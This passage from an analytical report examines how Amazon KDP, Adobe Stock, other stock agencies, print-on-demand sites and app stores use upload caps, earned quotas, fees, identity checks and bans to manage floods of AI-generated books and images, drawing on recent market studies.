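| September 2023 | 3 a day | 1,095 | 20 days |
| 2025 | 10 a week | 520 | 6 weeks |
| 21 September 2026 | 2 per format a week | 104 in each format | 30 weeks |

The 2025 step is the least certain. *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune a week before the latest cut, still gave the limit as three a day. The latest cap may be looser than it looks, because Amazon may count each format separately. An operator who published each book in only one format could then list six different books a week, or 312 a year.

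### One account, any number of pen names

Amazon's *Kindle Direct Publishing Terms and Conditions* (2024) allow each publisher one account at a time and bar anyone whose account Amazon terminates from opening another. Amazon's *Manage Your KDP Account* also rules out a second account under a different email address. Amazon offers to merge accounts for authors who already have two.

Companies may be an exception. Kindlepreneur's *Amazon Account Suspension* reports that a separate business with its own US tax number can have its own account. If Amazon applies that generally, a person who registers several companies could hold several accounts without breaking the rule.

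Amazon's identity checks vary from person to person. According to Amazon's *Verify your identity*, the company may ask for a government-issued document when someone sets up an account, or later for further protection against fraud. The applicant photographs the physical document, such as a passport, and may also have to take a selfie. Amazon may record part of the session to catch replayed or faked images, and may look at device and network information. The result usually takes about 30 seconds.

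The applicant can't use KDP's publishing features until the check is complete. Someone who runs out of attempts can't try again, and Amazon may close the account. A company verifies through an authorised representative, who shows a personal document.

When the check began, Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, wrote that Amazon had presumably introduced it because of books that imitate established authors or otherwise deceive customers. A document check makes the sellers of such books easier to trace. It does less to enforce the one-account rule, because Amazon says it doesn't create biometric templates from the selfies or use the selfies for biometric identification. Amazon therefore can't search its other accounts for the same face, and has to rely on details such as names, bank accounts and tax numbers.

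Amazon must validate an author's tax identity before the author can publish a new Kindle book, whereas payout-linked KYC would wait until there was money to pay. A flooder who wants a second account therefore needs a second tax identity that passes validation, not just the 12-cent phone code from the previous section.

None of these measures limits how many author names one account can use. Amazon allows pen names and keeps authors' real names off its website, as long as the account is under the real name. This lets a novelist who also writes for children keep the two careers separate, but it also lets an operator with one account appear to be fifty authors.

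Amazon pays royalties about 60 days after the end of the month in which a book sells, so an author waits two to three months. If Amazon terminates the account, it may withhold all unpaid royalties for another three months to cover refunds and other deductions. It owes no royalties on a book that breaks its content guidelines, and it can reclaim what it has already paid on that book. The guidelines allow machine-written text but require authors to declare it.

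Because of the delay, unpaid royalties act like a deposit that grows with sales. If Amazon closes a flooder's account after ten weeks, as in the earlier arithmetic, it will have paid royalties on at most the first ten days of sales. It can keep the rest if the books broke the guidelines. Losing that money could hurt a flooder more than the cap does, but only if Amazon finds the account within those ten weeks.

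### Three times as many books

Amazon doesn't publish figures for KDP uploads, so researchers have had to count books themselves. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) searched Amazon for new English-language ebooks in each of 30 categories, month by month from 2020 to 2025, and recorded the number of results.

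Amazon shows only part of a long list of results, so Reimers and Waldfogel could not collect every book. They drew ten random pages of 16 titles for each category and month, then weighted the titles by the size of the category. In the seven largest categories they sampled from subcategories, because otherwise they would have seen only books published near the start or end of the month. The sample has over 330,000 books and represents about ten million. To measure how much readers used each book, they counted its customer ratings and adjusted for how long it had been on sale.

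They also collected every ebook released since 2008 in eight small subcategories, such as US travel and sports biography. These titles, about 479,000 in all, let them follow individual author names over time.

Monthly releases stayed at about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022, then rose to over 300,000 by late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022. The counts include ebooks from traditional publishers, but US copyright registrations for literary works were almost the same in 2024 as in 2020, which suggests that most of the growth was in self-publishing.

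The cap of three titles a day was in force for most of that rise, and the cap of ten a week for part of it.

### Did the early caps stop anyone?

The early caps were far too high to affect most authors. In each year from 2015 to 2022, the tenth most prolific author name in the eight subcategories had about 20 releases. By 2025 the figure was above 100, still only a fifth of what a cap of ten titles a week would allow.

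The January version of the paper also identifies 36 authors who debuted in 2024 or 2025 and already had 50 or more titles in those subcategories. One had 172 titles in 2025 alone, or 3.3 a week. Another had 456 in all, which would average under nine a week even if every one had been published in 2025. An author publishing steadily at that rate could have stayed within the caps using one account.

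Some of these authors may also have released books in other subcategories, or tried to upload fifty in one day and had to wait. We also can't tell how many books people would have uploaded without a cap. But the numbers fit Amazon's prediction that the 2023 cap would affect very few publishers.

If authors published at a steady pace, the new cap would not affect many more names. It allows at most 104 titles a year, which is close to the 2025 output of the tenth most prolific name, so only about ten names in the eight subcategories would have exceeded it. The author with 456 titles would have needed more than four years to publish them under the new cap.

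A cap on each account also doesn't limit the total number of new titles. The increase of 200,000 ebooks a month is about 46,000 a week. At three titles a day, 2,200 accounts could have supplied all of it, and at ten a week, 4,600 could have. Under the present cap it would take about 23,000 accounts, which is a lot for one operator but very few for a service open to the public in many countries.

### Many accounts or many authors?

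Author names can't show whether the growth came from a few operators or many people. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author identified as "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. A count of author names would list this person as 21 authors with about ten books each. Under either of the early caps, one account would have been enough to publish all of these books, but an operator with 21 accounts could produce the same pattern of names.

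The loose caps also gave operators little reason to open more accounts. One account could publish over a thousand titles a year under as many names as its owner liked, so a second was mainly useful as a backup in case Amazon terminated the first. Under the 2026 cap, however, an operator who wants to publish 200 books a year in one format needs two accounts.

The revised paper of May 2026 has better evidence on who uses AI. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews through the detector Pangram and counted any book with some detected AI text as an AI book. In the eight subcategories, AI books made up more than 40% of the 2023–2025 releases by authors who had debuted since 2023, compared with about 10% for authors who had published before. The 1,436 new authors they picked at random had only 2,000 books between them, so detected AI use is common among names with one or two books. This could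 mean that many newcomers were trying AI, or that some operators invented a new name for every book.

The output of established authors is stronger evidence that real people are publishing more. Authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 increased their output from 2024 onwards, and an operator can't easily invent a name with a publishing record from 2015. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at 385 author names that kept releasing books with substantial AI text after their first one, and found that 287 published more per month than before. The increase was widespread, although the most productive quarter of these names accounted for 60.5% of the later books.

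STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also introduced a cap, limiting each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for previous editions. Fake authors are unlikely to explain the increase, because submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

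An author who used to submit one paper and now submits three is still within the limit, as is a newcomer who submits one. Books are a different market because money is at stake and pen names are allowed. But submissions to STOC doubled even though authors have to use their own names, so the tripling on Amazon is not by itself a sign of fake accounts.

The number of books most likely grew because many people began publishing with AI, while a small number of heavy producers added large numbers of titles. Amazon could test this by counting the verified people, tax numbers and bank accounts behind each month's releases. Borrowed identities would make these counts less accurate, but they would still be much better evidence than author names.

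### Do buyers want the extra books?

Whether the growth counts as flooding depends on how many of the books buyers want. In the May revision, the share of new releases with detected AI text was close to zero through 2022 and averaged 53% in 2025, or about 1.6 million books that year. About 1.5 million other books were released in 2025, compared with 1.3 million in total in 2022, so books containing AI text account for most of the growth.

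Most of them attract few readers. They averaged about 6 ratings, compared with about 82 for the rest, partly because they are newer. After adjusting for age and comparing books from the same category and month, Reimers and Waldfogel still found 61% fewer ratings. Among the most prolific newcomers, the author with 456 titles had received 37 ratings in total, or one for every twelve books, and the others had received none. The May revision leaves out this passage.

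Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated the effect on consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Their estimates fell sharply between versions:

| Version | Comparison | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books of 2023–2025 quality, but only as many as in 2020–2022 | −13% |
| January 2026 | Actual releases, 2023–2025 against 2020–2022 | +21% |
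| January 2026 | Twice as many releases as before | +24% |
| January 2026 | Three times as many releases as before | +53% |
| May 2026 | All 2023 releases against only those without AI text | +0.44% |
| May 2026 | The same for 2024 | +3.26% |
| May 2026 | The same for 2025 | +7.23% |

The researchers asked different questions in the two versions. In January they had no AI detection, so they compared whole periods and counted every change in the book market as part of the AI era's effect. In May they asked how much worse off readers would be if the AI books of a given year had not existed. The May question is more relevant to a marketplace considering restrictions on such books, though it assumes that human authors would have written the same books either way.

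Even the January method has produced more than one estimate. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives a gain of about 5% for actual releases and 10% for a tripling of releases. The May figure for 2025 ranges from about 3% to 10%, depending on how readily readers switch between books. The abstract of the latest revision, which Reimers and Waldfogel retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest.

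All of these estimates probably leave out some of the harm from flooding. In this kind of model, adding an unwanted book to the shop can't make a reader worse off. The model doesn't count the time real readers spend finding the good books among the bad ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full texts of 14,419 self-published genre novels, released between January 2023 and March 2026, through an AI-text detector and matched each book to daily sales figures from a major publisher's data. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales.

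However, the AI books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The author name with the most revenue from such books took in $1.7 million before Amazon's commission from just eight titles, so no plausible cap on uploads would affect a seller like that.

Other authors seem to be earning less per book. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books from 2023 and 2025 by their revenue around release, up to 90 days after they went on sale. Among titles that sold at least one copy, average revenue fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight when they counted only books with no AI text.

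They also report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. Those multiples exaggerate how much the market grew, because the sample excludes books published before 2023 and so starts with almost no books. Comparing 2023 and 2025 releases avoids that problem, but it can't prove that AI books caused the decline.

This is consistent with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that established authors are releasing more books than before, because an author can publish more books and earn less from each one.

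### Since the September cut

Nobody appears to have published a count of new releases since the cap fell to two a week. Reimers and Waldfogel's counts end in December 2025, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales data end in June 2026. The cut is still a good natural experiment because anyone can repeat the monthly searches on Amazon's site.

Releases should have dropped sharply in October 2026 if a few thousand busy accounts produced the growth, but barely changed if most of it came from people with one or two books each. A drop followed by a recovery would be harder to interpret, because operators might have opened more accounts or more newcomers might have arrived, and only Amazon could tell which.

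### Refusing books instead of rationing them

Holloway reports a different approach at the ebook retailer Rakuten Kobo, whose chief, Michael Tamblyn, says it rejects 45% of the titles people try to upload. Tamblyn describes this as putting writers first, partly because it leaves his staff more time for human authors.

Kobo's refusals and Amazon's cap affect different people. Someone who uploads one poor machine-written book a year will never reach a cap of two a week, but Kobo can refuse the book. If most of the growth comes from people like that, only judging individual titles or changing what a title can earn will reduce it much. But a flooder can offset a 45% refusal rate by uploading 1.8 times as many books, unless Kobo counts refusals against the account.

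Refusing titles also requires a person or program to judge them, which introduces the errors of content detection. The 45% figure doesn't show how many refused books came from honest authors. A cap can delay a good book, but it can't misjudge one because it applies to every book regardless of content.

According to Children's Book Mastery's *5 self-publishing changes children's book authors need to know (2026)*, the US bookseller Barnes & Noble has capped accounts at 100 titles in total and removes print books priced below a set minimum. An author publishing at KDP's full rate would reach 100 titles in less than a year. KDP's cap only delays an author with 150 books, while Barnes & Noble's permanently excludes a third of those books.

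### What the rules cost honest authors

To enforce the one-account rule, Amazon has to decide when two accounts belong to the same person. *Your Amazon KDP Account Was Closed*, a guide from a publishing-services company, warns that authors can get into trouble when two accounts seem connected, for example by sharing an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Two writers in one household usually share a connection, so they can look like one person with two accounts.

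Published evidence of such mistakes is anecdotal. In February 2023, a reader commenting on WritersWeekly's *Amazon KDP Terminates ANOTHER Author's Account, AND Keeps Her Royalties!* described losing an account after Amazon alleged multiple accounts, which the reader denied. Amazon's replies seemed to be the same vague message reworded. The reader's only book had earned about $18 in its best month, so little money was at stake, but the closure also ended plans to publish a second.

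Umstattd (2026), in *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors*, says that more authors than ever are losing their accounts and that many of them did nothing wrong, but gives no count. The article is an interview with Lesley Hensell, whose consulting firm helps people recover suspended Amazon accounts and so benefits from their concern. Hensell says one of the biggest causes is copyright disputes in which someone copies a book, builds up sales and then reports the real author. Wrongly linked accounts may therefore be only a small part of the problem.

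Amazon's terms promise instructions for an appeal, and appeals can succeed. Larson's *KDP Account Suspended or Under Review* draws on a file that includes two KDP terminations, both of which Amazon reversed. Without a count of terminations and successful appeals, nobody outside Amazon can work out how often it closes an honest author's account.

When Amazon closes an account by mistake, it removes the author's books from sale, may hold the royalties and forbids the author to open another account. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an estimate that Amazon has 68% of global ebook sales, so an author who loses KDP loses access to most of the market. The lower cap could make such mistakes more common, because it gives both prolific writers and flooders more reason to open a second account, and gives Amazon more reason to look for accounts that seem connected.

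The cap delays authors, especially those who have regained the rights to their older books and want to publish them all at once. It also delays small presses that publish many authors through one account. Amazon offered exceptions to affected publishers in 2023 but, by Holloway's account, did not mention any in its short 2026 announcement.

As announced, the cap is also the same for every account. A new account may publish as many new titles as one with ten years of sales and no complaints, although Amazon has the records to tell them apart and could raise the cap as an account's sales grow.

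## Stock images and printed merchandise: upload quotas that sellers earn

Stock-image agencies let sellers with a good record upload more than newcomers, which Amazon's book service does not do. An agency licenses ready-made photographs, illustrations and video clips to publishers and advertisers, and pays the sellers a share of the price. Its reviewers look at submissions before they go on sale, so the agency learns something about an account from every batch.

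An earned quota bases an account's upload limit on that record. A new account may start with only a few images a week. The limit rises as reviewers approve its images and customers buy them, and falls as reviewers reject its images.

### Why an old account is worth more than a new one

If an account may submit the same number of items, q, every week, flooding is profitable when qT(r − g) > c + h, the inequality given earlier. Under an earned quota, q changes over time, so the sum of the weekly allowances replaces qT.

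Suppose a new account may submit 5 images a week and an established one 500. As before, each image costs nothing to make and earns ten cents. Over ten weeks, the new account submits 50 images and earns $5, while the established one submits 5,000 and earns $500. An operator would need 100 new accounts to earn the same $500. If each account costs $30 to open, the operator spends $3,000 to do so. If the agency asks only for a 26-cent phone code, the 100 accounts cost $26, and the quota does very little to deter the operator.

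The same figures limit what an operator would pay for an established account. An operator who can open 100 accounts for $26 would not pay much more than that for one account with a high quota. Once a stronger identity check raises the price of new accounts to $30 each, the established account is worth up to $500, and a photographer who is giving up stock work has an account worth selling.

A bought account starts losing its quota only when reviewers begin rejecting its junk. If reviews take six weeks, an account with a quota of 500 images a week could submit 3,000 before the first rejection. A cap on the number of items awaiting review prevents most of these uploads.

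Operators can also build a record themselves. Getting approvals may take only a few dozen decent images, but faking sales costs more. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a marketplace where contributors receive 33% of the net price. In the paper's example, a customer pays $30 for ten images and the artist gets $1 for each. An operator who bought their own images on those terms would lose $2 on each, so fifty fake sales would cost $100.

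### Adobe Stock's two limits

Adobe Stock is one of the few stock agencies that accept AI images from contributors, according to Shotkit. It requires contributors to label them. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), which draws on the blog of the photo producer Robert Kneschke, reports that Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025. With this volume, waiting times for review rose from a few days to more than two months in some cases.

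On 20 May 2025, Adobe (2025) announced a weekly submission limit and a separate cap on items awaiting review. Contributors who reach either one have to pause. In an email that a contributor posted in *Message about the upload limit* (2025), Adobe said the limit depended on the account, its performance and its approval rates. Adobe says on a help page that the limits are meant to reduce the number of pending files and the wait for review, which was then up to six weeks.

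Adobe has not published the formula. Most of what outsiders know comes from its contributor forum, where experienced volunteers who don't work for Adobe answer questions. One of them guessed in fahim7's thread *Upload limit* (2025) that Adobe withholds the details to stop people from getting around the limits. Another explained in rookiephotographer's thread *Approval rate* (2026) that the weekly limit resets after eight days and that both limits rise gradually with approvals and sales.

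Contributors report widely varying limits. One had a limit of 500 submissions a week, according to *Download limits* (2025). Another reported a drop from 300 to 100 and then to 22 in *Decrease in weekly limits and asset uploads* (2025). In May 2026, a volunteer in *I'm an Adobe Stock video content creator* advised a video maker to upload no more than five items a week until the account had a good acceptance history.

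For newcomers, the cap on pending items may matter more than the weekly limit. A volunteer in *New to Adobe Stock can't upload AI images anymore* said a new contributor could have 51 images pending and could upload more as reviewers worked through them. The contributor's account showed a wait of up to eight weeks. With that cap, an eight-week wait would allow only about six new images a week, and a four-week wait about thirteen.

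The cap therefore tightens for everyone when the queue grows, without any change to the formula. An operator who fills the queue from many accounts also slows down reviews for honest newcomers, who then can't submit anything more.

A quota of this kind needs a rule against opening more accounts, and Adobe introduced its rule eight weeks before the limits. Since 25 March 2025, contributors have needed written approval to create an additional account, according to Adobe's *Request an exception for multiple Contributor accounts*. Adobe considers exceptions for businesses that handle distinct types of content or have separate legal entities. It may terminate duplicate accounts that contributors use to bypass upload limits.

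Contributors who already had several accounts did not have to do anything. This spared honest businesses some disruption, but an operator who opened ten accounts in 2023 may still have all ten, now with two or three years of history.

Adobe's *Account and submission guidelines* require a contributor's name and country of residence to match their legal documents. Adobe also asks for tax and payment details, but the guidelines do not mention a routine document check or face scan.

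### What contributors say about the limits

Complaints on the forum show how the system can go wrong, but not how often. In December 2025, *Upload Limit Reached* (sansann, 2025) described a new account that had reached its limit without uploading anything. The contributor had completed the application and had no items pending or rejected. A volunteer replied that they had never seen a new account with a limit of zero.

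Another contributor joined in July 2025 and had about 1,570 approved images by October. In *Still experiencing upload limit after months and 1,500+ approved assets* (2025), this person reported a 19-day pause, even though their review queue had been empty for more than ten days. The images were AI-generated, reviewers had approved about 60% of those submitted, and around 30 had sold. A volunteer suspected the approval rate was too low. In *Submit Button Disabled 6 MONTHS*, posted in July 2026, adiwarman (2026) reported being unable to submit photos for half a year and receiving no explanation.

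Some of these pauses may be the quota working as Adobe intended. An account that uploads 2,600 images in three months and sells 30 is close to what the limits are meant to discourage. But the contributor could not tell whether the account had a low quota, a technical fault or an unannounced ban. Volunteers warned that Adobe would probably send a standard reply if asked.

New contributors also complained that the limits favour established ones. One replied to Adobe's announcement that long-standing contributors could still have more than 2,000 items under review. Earned quotas are meant to favour established contributors, but as a result a talented photographer who joins in 2026 has to wait longer for an income than one who joined in 2016.

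Changes in reviewers' standards can hurt established sellers too. PetaPixel quotes a contributor whose acceptance rate fell from 95% to 20% or less around March 2025, with "similar images" as the usual reason. Under a quota based on approvals, such a contributor would lose upload capacity as well as sales from the rejected images, even if their work had not changed.

Other contributors welcomed the limits. One, who mostly submitted vector graphics, reported 70 acceptances and one rejection soon after the limits began. Another thought reviews might speed up now that people could no longer send thousands of images a day.

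Some agencies publish their rules. Magnific's *Contributor Level Upload* sets out three levels. A newcomer submits 150 to 200 items for review and needs 500 published items to reach the top level, which allows 200 items a month. Rejected applicants can try again after a month, according to Magnific's *First upload* page. At Dreamstime, the weekly limit depends on the contributor's approval ratio, and exclusive contributors get 50% more, according to PhotographyTalk's *Dreamstime Review*.

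Publishing the quota levels lets honest sellers plan, but it also lets an operator work out the cheapest way to reach a higher quota. Magnific's entry requirement is also weaker than it was. It was once a substantial barrier, because preparing 150 saleable photographs could take a photographer months. Someone with an image generator can now produce that many in an afternoon, so the rule may hold back photographers more than flooders.

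### Did the limits slow the growth?

There are several counts of the AI-labelled items in Adobe's library, from Kneschke's blog and from a forum volunteer:

| Date | AI-labelled items | Share of library | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | 2.5% | Kneschke |
| January 2024 | 34 million | not given | Forum volunteer |
| May 2024 | not given | 15% | Kneschke |
| April 2025 | 313 million | 48% | Kneschke |
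| October 2025 | Nearly 400 million | 48% | Forum volunteer |

Adobe told PetaPixel that it disputes the percentage, but its quoted statement gives no other figure. The counts also depend on contributors labeling their AI-generated work, so the true share could be higher. In *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*, a video editor complained that at least three of ten clips downloaded as non-AI turned out to be AI-generated.

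The number of AI items grew by fewer than 87 million between April and October 2025, or about 14 million a month. That is half the rate at which Adobe accepted AI images at the start of the year, which is consistent with the limits having worked. However, reviewers had begun rejecting far more images before the limits took effect, and some contributors may have stopped labelling their AI images.

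The two counters may not have counted the same things either. The volunteer counted 839 million items in the whole library in October, while Kneschke counted 655 million in April. If both counts covered the same content, the library gained almost 100 million non-AI items in six months. That is hard to believe, because the first 342 million took two decades. The October count probably includes types of content that Kneschke left out. In that case, AI images have grown by even less than 14 million a month since April.

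Removing individual items had much less effect on the total. After Adobe expanded its moderation in mid-2024, it reclassified or removed more than 100,000 items, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe’s Promises to Creators* (2024). In early 2025, Adobe was accepting that many AI images every two and a half hours.

### What AI images did to one marketplace

A limit on newcomers keeps out useful images as well as junk, so the harm it does depends on what the newcomers would have uploaded. Goldberg and Lam studied this at one of the largest stock-image marketplaces, which they do not name. The marketplace announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images, and put the policy into effect six months later.

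Because of copyright concerns, the policy did not let contributors submit AI images that showed real brands. This exception let Goldberg and Lam estimate the policy's effects by comparing 395 search keywords for brands, such as "Starbucks", with about 1,450 ordinary ones, such as "tennis ball". The keywords covered about 3.3 million images by 62,000 contributors. Before the change, a typical ordinary keyword gained 37 images a month from about ten contributors.

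Their method, known as difference-in-differences, takes the change under the ordinary keywords and subtracts the change under the brand keywords. Anything that affected the whole marketplace then cancels out. For the number of images, contributors or sales Y under keyword m in month t, they estimated

log(Y + 1) = β₁ · (months 1–6 × ordinary) + β₂ · (month 7 onwards × ordinary) + keyword effect + month effect.

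Here β₁ measures the effect of the announcement and β₂ the effect once AI images could go on sale. Converted into percentages, the estimates for β₂ are roughly as follows:

| Monthly outcome | All images | Non-AI images only |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active contributors | +89% | −22% |
| New images that sold | +48% | −32% |

The paper's introduction gives smaller increases, 78% for images and 39% for sales. Those figures seem to come from reading the logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which understates large increases.

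The number of contributors of non-AI images fell, and the average quality of the remaining non-AI images rose. Goldberg and Lam interpret this as sellers leaving, mainly weaker ones. They measured quality with a model that predicted sales from the images themselves. Some of these sellers may have switched to AI instead of leaving. Production also fell by 11% in the six months after the announcement, before any AI images had arrived, so the prospect of competition alone may have discouraged some people.

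New images more than doubled while active contributors nearly doubled, so the average contributor added only about 16% more images under each keyword. The growth seems to come mostly from additional accounts, which may not belong to additional people. The study would count one operator with twenty accounts as twenty contributors. A single contributor who used AI to branch out from tennis balls to forty other subjects would also raise the contributor count under each of them. The marketplace's growth also came before Adobe, at least, restricted additional accounts.

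Buyers wanted some of the new images. But the sales estimate is uncertain, because Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, not when. They assumed that each sale happened in the month the image was published. When they spread sales over time, using a pattern from a smaller sample, the estimated rise in total sales shrank from 48% to about 13%. The estimated fall in sales of non-AI images stayed at around a third.

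The paper measured variety by converting each image into about a thousand numbers describing its content, then calculating how widely those numbers varied across a month's new images. Variety rose overall but fell among non-AI images. The size of the rise is unclear because the introduction puts it at 28% to 35%, while the main estimate is equivalent to about 6% of the average.

The effects were largest for unusual subjects. New images increased by about 163% under keywords with fewer images and 85% under those with more. Low quotas for new accounts could therefore hurt buyers most when they want subjects that the library barely covers. An agency could avoid some of this harm by granting extra uploads for subjects in short supply.

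Images of people also increased by 145%, compared with 87% for other images, even though the marketplace requires a signed release for anyone who appears. Sellers of non-AI pictures of people left at a somewhat lower rate. Goldberg and Lam suggest that photographers who can produce a real model's signature have an advantage that AI sellers find harder to copy.

The marketplace in the study also suspended the account of any contributor it found had lied about using AI, and removed all their images. This deters established sellers far more than new ones, who have little standing to lose.

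### Agencies that refuse AI images

Several agencies don't accept AI images from contributors. Shutterstock sells access to its own image generator but rejects contributors' AI images. Its *Content Policy Updates* say that nobody can prove ownership of an AI-generated image, and that the company can't check whether the artists behind the model's training data were paid. Its subsidiary Pond5 gives the same reasons. Getty Images banned AI images in 2022, and in October 2026 its sister site iStock still promised that people had made every picture in its library. *“Always AI-free” says iStock* (Juniper, 2026) points out that iStock also encourages customers to alter those pictures with AI.

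To enforce a ban on AI images, a marketplace has to detect them, which brings back the problems of content detection. According to Creative Bloq, Getty at first relied on users to report AI images while it worked on a filter that would read provenance records, the signed data some tools attach to a file to show how it was made. Such a filter would miss any AI image without a record. Getty's chief executive told Hyperallergic (*Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*) that, as far as the company knew, the ban affected very few images in its creative library.

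Stocksy, a smaller agency, has a stricter ban that also covers generative editing tools. Its editors look at files at full size. If they see signs of manipulation, they ask the contributor which tools they used, because ordinary retouching can leave similar marks. Stocksy says that both detection tools and human reviewers can make mistakes.

It makes sense to ask sellers about flagged images before punishing them. Suppose an agency used the best-balanced image detector from Yu and colleagues' tests, which caught 60% of AI images and falsely flagged 1.6% of genuine ones, and that its errors were independent. A photographer who submitted 100 genuine pictures would have an 80% chance of at least one false flag, so closing accounts after a single flag would remove most active photographers. Although the detector is too weak to judge one image, it can still separate accounts quite well, because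 over 100 images an honest account would collect one or two flags on average and an AI account about 60.

In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a photographer with an unusual style may set off the detector repeatedly. That is a reason for a person to look at the account before the agency closes it.

*Why was my content rejected as non-licensable content?* explains that Shutterstock's reviewers can reject AI images as non-licensable. Under the company's *Contributor Account and Content Submission Guidelines*, it can warn a contributor over repeated problems, then suspend or terminate the account. Contributors may not open a second account without permission or share a PayPal or similar account with another contributor. Shutterstock also withholds royalties until it has approved a tax form, which makes it harder for a banned seller to return.

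Some AI content still gets through. In May 2026, jackthegiantkiller reported in *User with Adobe AI generated footage is cross selling to Shutterstock* finding clips from Adobe's video generator on sale at Shutterstock, from a contributor with the same profile on Adobe Stock. When one agency bans AI content, sellers have a reason to remove the label that another agency requires.

By contrast, MotionElements' *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts* requires anyone who sells both AI-generated and other content to use a separate account for each. This keeps a photographer's approval record apart from their AI-generated work, but the agency then has to allow each person two accounts and prevent them from opening more.

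### Printed merchandise: tiers and fees

Print-on-demand companies face a similar problem with designs for T-shirts, mugs and posters. The seller uploads a picture, and the company prints it only when a customer orders, so keeping an unsold design on sale costs the seller nothing unless the company charges for it. The three best-known marketplaces each rely mainly on a different restriction. Their terms change often, and those given here date from 2023 to 2025.

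Sellers must apply to join Amazon's Merch on Demand, which is free and starts them with ten designs. As an account makes sales, it moves up through tiers of 25, 100, 500 and more. These tiers limit how many designs an account can have on sale at once, whereas Adobe and Amazon's book service limit how many items an account can submit each week. A flooder's account that stays at the lowest tier for a year still has only ten designs on sale, so a slow response to bad accounts does less damage.

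Redbubble lets anyone open a shop for free. Since 2023 it has sorted sellers into Standard, Premium and Pro accounts and deducted an account fee from Standard sellers' earnings, so a newcomer who sells nothing owes nothing. The fee lowers r, the income from each item in the inequality, for accounts that have not earned promotion. That makes a new account worth less to a flooder, but it also takes money from hobbyists who sell a few prints.

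Etsy checks sellers' identities and charges 20 cents to list an item for four months. In 2024 it began charging new sellers a one-time set-up fee, which sellers have reported as roughly $15 to $29. The set-up fee raises c, the cost of opening an account. The listing fee raises g, the cost of each item, which none of the quotas can do. If a junk design earns 10 cents and costs 20 cents to list, flooding loses money no matter how many accounts the operator has.

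It is hard to tell how much any of these rules reduced uploads. For example, if the number of sellers falls after a new fee, that could mean fewer flooders or fewer hobbyists.

A listing fee suits goods that sell for $20 or $30 better than it would suit stock images. In Goldberg and Lam's data from before AI images arrived, about 24% of new images under ordinary keywords sold. If each of those sold once and earned the artist $1, the average new image would earn 24 cents. Etsy's listing fee would take 20 cents of that, and artists would have to pay it before they knew which images would sell.

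## App stores: developer identity checks, testing rules and account bans

Google Play and Apple's App Store, the main app stores for Android phones and iPhones, require more of new sellers than Amazon's book service or Adobe Stock does. Developers pay a fee, prove who they are and submit each app for review. Google also requires many new developers to test their apps with other people before publishing them. Both companies publish yearly counts of the developer accounts they close, but it is hard to tell from these counts whether the rules work.

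### What it takes to open an account

Google Play charges developers a one-time fee of $25, and Apple charges $99 a year. According to Google's *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023* (2024), the company now asks for more identity information at sign-up. Organisations must give Google a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit identifier that the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet issues to companies. Apple also asks organisations for this number and may ask individuals for photo identification.

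| Step | Google Play | Apple | Effect on a flooder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $25 once | $99 a year | Raises c, the cost of an account |
| Identity check | Personal details and documents | Legal name, photo ID on request | Raises c |
| Company number | Organisations only | Organisations only | Raises c for a company account |
| Closed test | 12 testers for 14 days, new personal accounts only | None | Raises g, the cost of each app, and delays income |
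| Review | Every app | Every app and update | Lowers the number of apps that get listed, and can shorten T, the account's life |

The flooder in the earlier example made $2.10 a week from ten-cent items. At that rate, earning back Google's fee would take about 12 weeks, and earning back Apple's would take about 47, five weeks before it is due again. But an app that tricks people into an expensive subscription can earn far more than ten cents, and a developer pays the same fee for one app as for a hundred. Developers who give their apps away also have to pay these fees.

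Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It approved about 387,000 submissions after rejecting them.

Some developers change an app after it passes review. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) says the company removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 that had started out as harmless products, such as puzzles or calculators, and later became tools for financial fraud. Apple has to close the operator's account as well as remove the app, because the operator could do the same thing with another app.

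### Twelve testers for two weeks

In November 2023, Google announced that new personal accounts would have to test their apps with at least 20 people for two weeks (Google, 2023). It argued that apps whose developers use its testing tools get, on average, three times the installs and engagement. Developers who test were probably making better apps anyway, so this doesn't show that testing helps. Android Authority reported that Google cut the number of testers to 12 after independent developers complained that the rule was too burdensome.

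Under Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts*, a developer must currently share a private version of the app with at least 12 testers, who must stay enrolled for 14 days in a row. The developer then applies to publish and answers questions about how easy it was to find testers, what they said and what changed as a result. Google usually decides within a week, so a newcomer can wait about three weeks before earning anything. Google can also ask for more testing if the testers barely used the app.

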